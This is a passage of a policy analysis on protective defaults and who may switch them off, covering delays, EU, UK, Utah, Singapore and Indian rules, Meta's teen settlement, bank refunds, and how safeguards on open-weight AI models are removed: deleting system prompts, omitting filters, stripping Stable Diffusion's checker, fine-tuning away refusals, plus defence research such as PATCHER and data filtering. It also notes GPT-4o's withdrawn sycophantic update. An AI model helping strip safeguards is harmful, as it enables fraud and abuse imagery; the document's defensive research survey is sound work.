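It is less clear that the January decision should always be binding. Odysseus knew exactly what danger was coming and when it would end, but the phone owner is guessing. By June she may have a good reason to lift the restriction that she didn't foresee, such as a hospital asking her to install an unusual app. Mill argued that people can't sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future use of it, and that people should be able to withdraw from almost any personal commitment. She should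 therefore be able to cancel the restriction, but only after the same one-day wait.

This argument is much weaker when a company applies it to people who never asked for a restriction, because the company is then relying on an agreement they would have made but didn't. Dworkin makes a similar argument for laws, suggesting that rational people would accept some limits as insurance against their own weaknesses. He concedes that this amounts to something like a blank cheque and needs careful limits. A company could at least ask owners what they would want. If 90% of a random sample said, after a fair explanation, that they would want a one-day wait when a stranger was pressing them, that would be decent evidence for making the wait the default. The other 10% should still be able to decline it in advance.

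### When is a delay better than a lock or a free switch?

Locking the switch overrules owners who will still want the protection off tomorrow, when they are calm and have checked the facts, but leaving it free means a scammer's wishes can be mistaken for the owner's. In the right conditions, a delay avoids both problems, because the owner makes the final decision and nobody has to judge whether her reasons are good. Dworkin makes a similar argument about suicide, which is that rational people wouldn't agree to an absolute ban but might agree to a compulsory waiting period.

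A delay respects a person more than either alternative when all of these are true:

- There is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that pressure or a lie may be behind it.
- The harm would be serious and hard to undo.
- The pressure is likely to fade, or the lie to come apart, while the person waits.
- Waiting costs the person little, and they get what they asked for at the end without having to justify it.

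The delay should also be as short as possible. Dworkin holds that a society must use the least restrictive method that works, even if that method is expensive or inconvenient. If a one-hour wait stops as many scams as a one-day wait, Google should use the shorter wait.

Adults who want to see a blurred picture from their partner should be free to switch the blur off, because nothing suggests pressure and little is at stake. A delay does almost nothing for the man with the online girlfriend, because he will still hold his false belief the next day. He needs someone to show him evidence during the wait. An infected computer has to be restricted first, so that it doesn't go on attacking other people for a day while its owner thinks it over.

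Waiting also burdens some users much more than an average suggests. Mill wrote of taxes on alcohol that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the higher price. Similarly, a one-day wait amounts to a ban for someone who needs an unregistered app today.

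## What do laws require about defaults and off switches?

Few laws mention scam detectors or image blurring, but several specify whether similar protections are on by default and who may turn them off. They range in strictness from laws that guarantee users an easy way to opt out to a Singapore law that lets police stop an adult from sending their own money to someone they trust.

### Automatic updates in the European Union

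The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for most connected hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must supply products with "a secure by default configuration". Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". Users must also be able to postpone an update, and the instructions must explain how to turn automatic updates off.

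These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products that reach the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting.

An unpatched computer can endanger other people, so the EU had a stronger case for stopping users from turning off automatic updates than a phone company has for doing the same with a scam detector. The Act still lets users turn them off. Updates sometimes break things, and the Act's preamble exempts products from the automatic update requirements if they are intended for professional networks, especially industrial ones, where an automatic update could interrupt operations.

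Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible, so that users can stay safe without accepting the features. The rule covers updates rather than settings, so it probably won't make Google split Chrome's single switch for its writing tools and scam check, which makes users keep both or neither.

The Act probably won't oblige phone makers to turn on call detectors either, because it deals with attacks on the product, whereas a scam caller deceives the owner. It does require products to protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", which should help stop malicious software from disabling a scanner. This requirement much less clearly covers cases where a scammer coaches the owner into switching off protection, because the owner authorises the change, even if deceived.

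### Controls that companies must offer to adults

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social media services to offer adults features that limit their exposure to certain legal content, such as posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders, or that abuse people because of their race or religion. The features must make such posts less likely to appear or warn users about them. Companies can choose the default settings, but they must, as early as possible, give every registered adult the chance to keep or change each one. This duty continues until the user decides.

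The duty covers only services that Ofcom, the regulator, has placed in the Act's top category. Ofcom planned to publish the list in summer 2025 but delayed it after a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

British broadband customers also had to choose whether they wanted a filter, and most declined. A social media company can set its controls to "off" and let a hurried user confirm that setting with one tap. So although the Act guarantees adults a choice, it may not get many more of them to use the controls.

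Utah requires internet providers to filter out material harmful to minors if a customer asks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Data Service Provider Content Filtering*. Because the rule is opt-in, parents who don't know they can ask for a filter don't get one.

### Utah's filter for children's phones

Utah's Children's Device Protection Act took effect in January 2025 and covers phones and tablets made since then. Under the Utah Legislature's *Filter required* (2024), a device must ask the user's age during set-up and turn on a filter against obscene material if the user is a minor. An adult with the filter's password can turn it off. According to KSL's *License plate changes, smartphone filters*, many devices already had such a filter, but it was often off at purchase. The law therefore mainly changed the default.

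Amendments marked in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 104* (2024) replaced a requirement that the device "determine" the user's age with a duty to ask for it. A 12-year-old can therefore avoid the filter by claiming to be 30, and a manufacturer that made a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable. The advantage is that nobody has to prove their age to use a phone.

The Utah Legislature's *78B-6-2601 Definitions* (2024), which an amended version replaced on 1 October 2026, also limited the filter requirement to browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owned or controlled. A teenager might have avoided the filter by installing another company's browser.

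Utah's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per violation from a company that breaks the law, up to a total of $50,000. That is a small sum for a large phone maker. Class actions may be a bigger threat, and *Utah Code § 78B-6-2606* allows them if a manufacturer knowingly and wilfully breaks the filter rule.

Unusually, Utah also penalises people who remove someone else's protection. An adult who disables the filter on a child's device to show pornography to the child commits a crime, unless they are the child's parent or guardian. Parents can also sue anyone else who disables the filter if the child then sees obscene content. They can recover actual damages or, if those are hard to establish, $1,000 per violation. Both rules refer to a person who disables the filter, so they may not cover an adult who talks a teenager through disabling it.

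### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2026) described the terms as pending judicial approval. By default, people under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day across both apps and no access between midnight and 6 am, apart from messaging. They will need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit.

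Unlike Utah's phone makers, Meta can't rely on the age users give. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, it must apply some form of age check to every user in the participating states. EFF (2026), which opposes the deal, quotes the clause requiring Meta to treat users who haven't been checked as teenagers "regardless of their stated age" once their accounts are 14 days old.

EFF takes this to mean that adults who decline the check will get the teenage restrictions. The clause is less definite, because it gives people who say they are 18 or over a separate set of protections, which EFF doesn't list. EFF also expects the rule to cover existing users, and the wording is broad enough to include them. But Meta may be able to assess many of them from information it already holds, such as the age of their account.

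In contract law, a "penalty default" is a default that people will want to escape, which pushes them to reveal information, in this case their age. Someone who stays in a teenage account may not want its protection, but may be refusing to let Meta check their age. The share of users who keep the default would therefore be an even worse measure of approval here than it was for Sky's filter.

The settlement limits only one of the two errors an age check can make. A teenager whom Meta takes for an adult is a miss, and an adult whom Meta takes for a teenager is a false alarm. The clauses that EFF quotes cap misses as follows:

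| Age check | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own method, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own method, within two years | 5% | 10% |

EFF points out that there is no cap on how many adults Meta can misclassify as teenagers. Meta could therefore miss fewer teenagers by demanding stronger evidence that a user is an adult, even if that put many more adults in teenage accounts. If it misclassified 2% of 100 million adults, two million people would have to appeal or accept the restrictions. Meta must decide appeals in a "timely manner" and give reasons, but the clause sets no deadline.

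EFF's other main objection is that the deal increases surveillance. Meta has to monitor adult accounts for signs that someone cheated the age check. Teenagers who want looser settings must link their account to a parent's, which shows the parent who they message with and how long they use the apps. EFF would prefer to give users of all ages time limits they control.

Meta presents the agreement as a way to support teenagers and give parents more control. Meta says in its announcement that it will strengthen the technology that identifies teenagers who give an adult birthday, but it doesn't mention the 14-day rule. *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, criticises the deal for relying on access limits and optional features instead of making Meta fix the design that keeps teenagers scrolling. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay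 and personalised recommendations, for example, but both stay on by default.

Meta puts the payment at about $18 billion, while OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports up to $17.1 billion. Meta says the states receive about $5.3 billion of it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, but the condition also gives states a financial reason to press for age checks elsewhere, as EFF points out.

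### India's order to preload an app

India tried to put a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on every new phone. The app lets people block stolen phones and report fraudulent calls. It isn't protective AI as defined here, but the order to install it raised the same question of whether users should be able to turn it off.

On 28 November 2025 the Department of Telecommunications ordered manufacturers and importers to preinstall the Sanchar Saathi app. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Government withdraws mandatory smartphone app order following privacy backlash* reports that the government issued the order confidentially and gave companies 90 days to comply. Companies also had to try to use software updates to add the app to phones already in sales channels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Telecommunications adopted directions mandating installation of Sanchar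 Saathi mobile application*.

The order required companies to ensure that the app's "functionalities are not disabled or restricted", ThePrint reported. From the order alone, a manufacturer couldn't have been sure whether this meant that it mustn't install a version with features disabled or that owners mustn't be able to remove the app. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, later wrote that owners could delete it, according to The Tech Outlook's *Mandatory Pre-Installation of Sanchar Saathi App Withdrawn by Government of India*.

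The government withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after issuing it. Bloomberg's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to public and opposition party concerns about privacy and surveillance. The government instead cited the app's growing popularity, with 600,000 people registering to download it in one day, ten times the previous rate. The backlash is the more likely reason, since the order's publicity probably caused much of that rise. Still, the figure suggests that a government can get many people to install a protective app without requiring it.

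### Singapore's power to stop a payment

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police restrict the bank accounts of an adult who insists on paying a scammer. It would cover the man in the earlier example who has read his bank's warnings but still believes his online girlfriend is genuine.

An officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The restriction must also be necessary to protect the person, and the police may use it only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. Under the text on Singapore Statutes Online, the police must consider how much time relatives, officers or charities need to reduce the risk, so the restriction is meant to give them time to change the victim's mind.

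According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), the order normally goes to the country's seven main retail banks and stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and all credit. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a maximum of about 180 days. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal. This is a weak safeguard for such a severe restriction, because the head of the police judges an appeal against a police decision.

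The police have rarely used the power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, seven and a half months after the law took effect, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). For comparison, victims made the transfer themselves in about 2,300 reported scams a month in the first half of 2026, though many of them had probably paid before anyone could intervene.

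Nine of the 12 orders were still in force in February. The police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk, and two had reached the time limit. The ministry didn't report whether those two people then sent the money. Three completed cases are far too few to show how often the extra time changes someone's mind.

Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, although they weren't suspected of a crime. The police approved the requests. A member of parliament asked about milder restrictions, such as limits on transaction size, but the government decided not to prioritise them because the banks said they would need significant system changes. Under Dworkin's rule, the government would have to use the least restrictive method even if it were expensive.

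The government has since proposed to extend the Act. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would allow orders to service providers other than banks, including orders to disable accounts. Its stated aim is to prevent scam-related offences, so some of these orders would probably restrain suspected scammers instead of protecting victims.

### Who pays after a switch-off?

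In Britain, whether a bank must refund a scam victim depends on who made the payment. Suppose a caller persuades a woman to turn off Google Play Protect and install a malicious app. If the caller then uses the app to empty her account without her consent, the payment is unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, her bank must refund the money, minus up to £35, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting her login details or following the account's terms.

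If the caller persuades her to send the money herself, the Payment Systems Regulator's reimbursement rules apply. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000 per claim for most transfers between UK accounts. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost equally. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, so a victim who loses £2,000 gets at least £1,900 back.

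A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, which requires far more than an ordinary mistake. Under the rules, customers should take account of specific warnings from their bank or the police, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions and cooperate with a report to the police. A bank can't refuse on this ground if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam.

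Ignoring a warning could therefore count as gross negligence, but only if the bank had clearly told the customer that this particular payment was probably a scam. A standard message that appears before every transfer isn't enough, and even a customer who ignores a specific warning isn't automatically grossly negligent. An alert from a phone's scam detector comes from Google, not from the bank or the police, so ignoring it doesn't by itself breach the rule on warnings. It would also be hard to call someone extremely careless for ignoring a detector whose alarms are mostly false.

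The reimbursement rules don't require customers to run a scam detector or a malware scanner, so turning one off should rarely be enough to lose a refund. A bank has a stronger argument when the payment was unauthorised, because its terms may require customers to keep their devices secure, but it would still have to prove gross negligence. That may be difficult if the customer turned off a scanner months earlier because of false alarms, which is a common choice, or was deceived by a scammer into doing so.

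The hardest case is when a bank tells a customer during the scam that the caller is a criminal and that she must turn the scanner back on. If she refuses and pays the caller, the bank has a much stronger argument. But that argument rests mainly on her ignoring the warning, and the scammer may have told her that the bank's staff were part of the fraud.

Refusing refunds after any switch-off would give owners a reason to leave their scanners on. It would do little for coached owners, who don't know they are about to become victims. It would also weaken banks' incentive to stop suspicious payments, because the customer would bear the loss.

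### The rules side by side

| Rule | Default | Who may change it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Automatic security updates on, where suitable, from December 2027 | The user | Fines on the manufacturer of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company decides, then offers each adult the choice | Any adult user | Fines on the company of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
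| Utah's device-filter law | Filter on if the user gives an age under 18 | An adult with the password | Lawsuits by the attorney general or parents |
| Meta's settlement | Restrictions on for teenagers, with a 14-day rule for users without an age check | A parent for most teenage limits; adults can take the age check | Appeal to Meta; enforcement by the states |
| India's Sanchar Saathi order | App installed on every new phone | Unclear in the order; the owner, according to the minister | None needed after the government withdrew it |
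| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act | No restriction until the police issue an order | The police | Appeal to the Commissioner of Police |

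## Which safety layers survive when a model runs on the user's own machine?

Most of these laws rely on a company that still controls the product, such as a phone maker that installs a filter or a bank that can hold a payment. A company that publishes an open-weight model loses much of that control once people download it. Users can avoid some safety layers by not running them, while others take real work to remove.

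### One request, hosted and local

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an e-mail that poses as a bank and asks customers for their passwords. With a hosted model, the company's software adds instructions that tell the model how to behave. A filter may check the request before it reaches the model. The model has been trained to decline such requests, and if it answers anyway, a second filter may stop the e-mail before the user sees it. The company can also keep a record and suspend the account if the user keeps trying. The user can't switch off any of these layers and can only try other wordings.

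The same person could run an open-weight model on a laptop. The program that runs it may add instructions, but the user can edit or delete them. No filter checks the request unless the user or the program's maker has installed one. The model may still decline, because its tendency to refuse is built into the parameters the user downloaded. If it does write the e-mail, no company has a record of it or an account to suspend.

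A company that hosts its model can also correct mistakes after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop offering that model but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

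A safer version helps only the people who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can't see how people use a downloaded model, so they may never learn that someone is misusing it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

### Instruction text and separate filters

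Instruction text, often called a system prompt, is the easiest layer to remove. The program sends it as ordinary text with each request, so the user can delete it without changing the model's knowledge or skill. If it also contains useful guidance, such as the preferred language, the user can keep those lines and delete the rest.

A separate filter is a second AI model that classifies messages instead of answering them. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The program sends the filter the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and uses the filter's classification to decide whether to continue.

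According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), whoever runs the gpt-oss-safeguard filter writes its rules, and the filter reads them each time it classifies a message. A school could write a rule against helping pupils cheat in exams and change it the next day without retraining the filter. However, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that, according to OpenAI, classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

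Leaving out the filter doesn't make the main model's answers worse, and it makes the program faster and lighter. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, has about 20 billion parameters, which take up about 10 GB of memory at four bits each. Leaving out the filter also avoids its false alarms. Someone who trains bank staff to recognise fraud may need a realistic fake e-mail, which a filter could block for the same reason it blocks a criminal's.

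Casper and colleagues say such filters are valuable alongside an open-weight model but trivial for anyone who has the model to disable. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that filters also don't stop people from changing the main model's parameters.

A filter can still work well if the person it restrains doesn't control the machine. If a school runs the model on its own server, the model is effectively hosted for the pupils, who can't remove the filter, and the school doesn't want to. The filter is weakest when the person who wants the blocked answer also owns the computer. The same is true of the permission checks in a locally run coding agent.

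### What do local applications do by default?

Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for running models on a personal computer, load whichever model the user picks. A filter such as Llama Guard is a separate model, so someone has to download it and connect it to the first.

OpenAI's help page points users to guides for running gpt-oss in Ollama. It lists the gpt-oss-safeguard filter as a separate pair of models, for use on "infrastructure you control". A gpt-oss download therefore doesn't include the filter, which is opt-in unless the application's maker adds it. The separate release isn't evidence of whether Ollama or LM Studio adds its own filter.

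Several other developers publish filters alongside their main models. Casper and colleagues list Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, Granite Guardian from IBM and NemoGuard from NVIDIA. These filters protect people only in programs that use them, so the number published is a poor measure of protection.

### The image checker in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator first released in 2022, came with an optional checker for sexual content. The checker examines each finished picture. If the picture looks too much like sexual content, the program shows a black image instead.

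Because the checker acts last, leaving it out doesn't affect picture quality. Removing it takes a little more technical knowledge than deleting instruction text, but only the first person to build an application without it needs that knowledge. Everyone who installs that application gets a generator with no checker and may not know that one was removed.

An adult who removes the checker because it blacks out harmless paintings harms nobody. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. A filter that users can remove offers almost no protection against someone determined to make such images.

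### Refusals that are part of the model

A developer trains a model to refuse by showing it many examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, adjusting its parameters until it tends to decline similar requests. The same parameters also help produce ordinary answers, so the user can't simply leave the refusals out. But further training can undo the refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

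The report adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove these safeguards. Some remove them by accident. Tse and colleagues describe evidence that training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. A company that trains a model on its customer service records could therefore make it less cautious without intending to. Chrome users similarly lost a scam check when they deleted a 4 GB file, but Chrome has a settings page that mentions the loss, and the company would have no such notice.

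People without the skill to alter a model can download an altered copy.

### How many altered models are there?

Two studies have counted altered language models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, or less than 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

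10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published, which gave 17,727 candidates. An AI model classed 3,471 as original altered models and 8,164 as compressed copies of them, which run more easily on home computers. Most of the rest were false positives.

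| Count | Period | Altered models found | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To 2025 | 11,598 | Altered language models on Hugging Face |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 11,635 | Originals and compressed copies |

The two larger totals are almost equal, but they cover different periods, so neither confirms the other. The 10a Labs figures are counts of repository pages, and two pages can hold the same parameters. Both studies also miss models that people altered but didn't share.

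On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, mostly from other people's accounts. Removing the original therefore leaves most of its copies online. Production also rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once software had automated much of the work.

These counts don't measure how many people use altered models, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. But at least one model had over 2.5 million, so the typical number is probably far below the average.

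Using an altered model does not show that someone wants to do harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. New applications became more common in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install, several months before the jump in model production. This suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models available.

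Model size still limits what people can do at home. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary laptops and graphics cards, made up 41% of the altered models and copies. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that their risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

### Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

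Tamper resistance is how much later training a safeguard can withstand. Researchers often measure it in steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once, using a batch of text. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps is harder to remove than one that lasts 100. But Casper and colleagues argue that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, so a defence can only make this harder.

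A method called PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), prepares a model by rehearsing the attack before release. The developer first trains a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how far its parameters move. The developer then trains the original to keep giving safe answers even with that movement added. In symbols, this second stage minimises

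*αL*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *δ* for the movement that the simulated attack caused, and *L* for how badly the model predicts safe answers. The weight *α* sets how much the developer cares about safety after an attack compared with safety before it. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every update, which made long attacks too expensive to rehearse. PATCHER reuses each one for many updates.

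The researchers then attacked the defended model with three sets of harmful training data and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, it complied with 18.2% of them after the first attack, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After the third attack, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%. The paper's headline improvements of 53% to 68% all come from the first set of data, where PATCHER did best. Across the tests, the defended model still complied with 16% to 71% of harmful requests.

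An attacker can also keep training the model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences and tested six of them on four open-weight models, at three training speeds each. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. On one model at the highest speed, the defended versions ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one.

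One defence did keep harmfulness low on one of the models, and in some runs the model became more harmful only as it became less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. But the defences generally failed because the developer has to choose one before release, based on a guess about how long an attack will last, and the attacker can then train for longer. PATCHER came out after this study, so it wasn't among the six.

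Outside testers have generally found these methods weaker than their inventors did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget unwanted abilities withstand only several hundred steps of attack by other researchers. So these defences can delay an attacker, but developers can't yet rely on them to last.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

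A model that refuses a task still has the ability to do it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning a dangerous subject by removing text about it before training. This filtering suits specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It wouldn't help with the fake bank e-mail, because any model that can write a polite business letter can write one.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text, and for the others they filtered out documents about biology that could be relevant to biological weapons.

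The filter first looked for listed terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to be flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the remaining 8.4%. In a more selective version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the models.

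The researchers tested what the models knew about the subject with multiple-choice questions. A model can score well on such questions without knowing the subject. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the sensitive questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

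The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the same models withstood with earlier safeguards. Later training on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the rival methods.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, because assembling it takes expert knowledge. Their models were weaker than others of the same size, so the result may not hold for the best models.

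### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A local model connected to a search engine could find such a passage itself.

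Circuit breaking, another safeguard, did help here. It trains models so that harmful material disrupts their internal processing, and these models had trouble using the abstract. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the person lacks. Someone who has the right paper can read it without a model, so the model adds less than it would by recalling the information unaided. It could still add a good deal by explaining a paper the person doesn't understand. The same weakness helps legitimate users, such as a virologist who can give a filtered model the papers it needs.

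Filtering also seems to work only for some subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing text on a whole field of science gives lasting protection, while removing toxic language or a very narrow topic doesn't. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Computer security is especially difficult to filter because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

### Does the resistance hold up?

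Research in 2026 has both strengthened and weakened the case for filtering training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn dangerous skills. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model's grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power.

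The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models that cause the most concern are much larger than those tested. Rathi and Radford could also still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use both layers.

In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models in a different way and found that much of the filtered model's advantage disappeared (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). On questions the models hadn't trained on, the unfiltered model's lead after the attack shrank from about 15 percentage points to six. This shows that the number of steps a model withstands depends partly on the attack, so 10,000 steps is not a guaranteed minimum. The attacks ran for only 293 steps and were repeated only three times, so they don't show that filtering is useless.

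Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and trained the model against the unwanted subject from the start. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text each finished model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the results were:

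| Defence | Later training needed (million tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2× |
| Filtering with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 | 20× |

DETER's advantage over document filtering was only about threefold in the smallest model, so this method too may work better in larger models. It did some damage to performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but less than token filtering did in the largest model.

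A twentyfold increase in the text an attacker needs can still leave the total small. Glarou and Jaggi trained the model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens, so an attacker could undo this part of the defence with about 0.01% as much text. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much larger 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. Learning to predict medical articles in general is probably much easier than learning to answer specialist questions, and on medical questions DETER's largest model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack.

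*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes data filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. The study removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins and no worse at others. Because the data must be filtered before training starts, adding this safeguard to a finished model means training a new one.

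Few developers report using the stronger layers. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Developers may do more than they write down, but someone choosing a model to download can't tell from these documents how long its safeguards would last.

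## Does the evidence from phones and browsers apply to open models?

Most people keep a protection that is on by default. About 70% of the customers in Sky's roll-out kept some filtering, and Meta reports that 99% of people kept Instagram's nudity blurring on. If users of open-weight models behave the same way, a removable filter may be enough to protect them. But it is probably not enough to protect other people from them, because the few who remove it may be the ones who would do nearly all the harm.

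### How much harm remains?

The harm that a removable layer fails to prevent depends on two numbers:

share of harm remaining = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

Here *r* is the share of potential harm among people who remove the layer, and *c* is the share of potential harm among everyone else that the layer stops. Potential harm is the harm that would occur if nobody had the layer. The harm that remains is all of the removers' share plus whatever the layer misses among people who keep it.

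| | Layer stops half (*c* = 0.5) | Layer stops 90% (*c* = 0.9) | Perfect layer (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.01 | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| *r* = 0.25 | 63% | 33% | 25% |
| *r* = 0.95 | 98% | 96% | 95% |

Any of these values of *r* is possible when 1% of users remove the layer, because *r* is a share of harm, not of people. Suppose a million people use a model and 10,000 of them remove its filters. If those 10,000 are as likely as anyone else to be harmed by bad medical advice, they account for 1% of that harm. But they may also include nearly everyone who wants the model to write fake bank e-mails. They could then account for 95% of the potential fraud, which would make them, on average, about 1,900 times as dangerous as users who kept the filters. This is plausible, since most people wouldn't write such an e-mail with any software.

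The retention rate is 99% for both harms, so the developer can't use it to work out how much of either remains. To estimate *r*, the developer would need to know what people do after they remove a filter, which it can't see once they have downloaded the model. *r* can also change, because false alarms give harmless users a reason to remove a filter, and an application that comes without one means nobody who uses it has to remove anything.

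### A model that advises a vulnerable user

Suppose a man with depression talks to a model on his laptop. He may have chosen a local model so that no company could read what he writes. A local filter could recognise messages about suicide and show him a crisis line number without sending anything to anyone.

This filter protects the person who controls it, as a scam detector does, so the evidence about defaults applies fairly well. He probably won't find and install the filter himself. If it comes with the application, he will probably keep it, though he may still not call the number.

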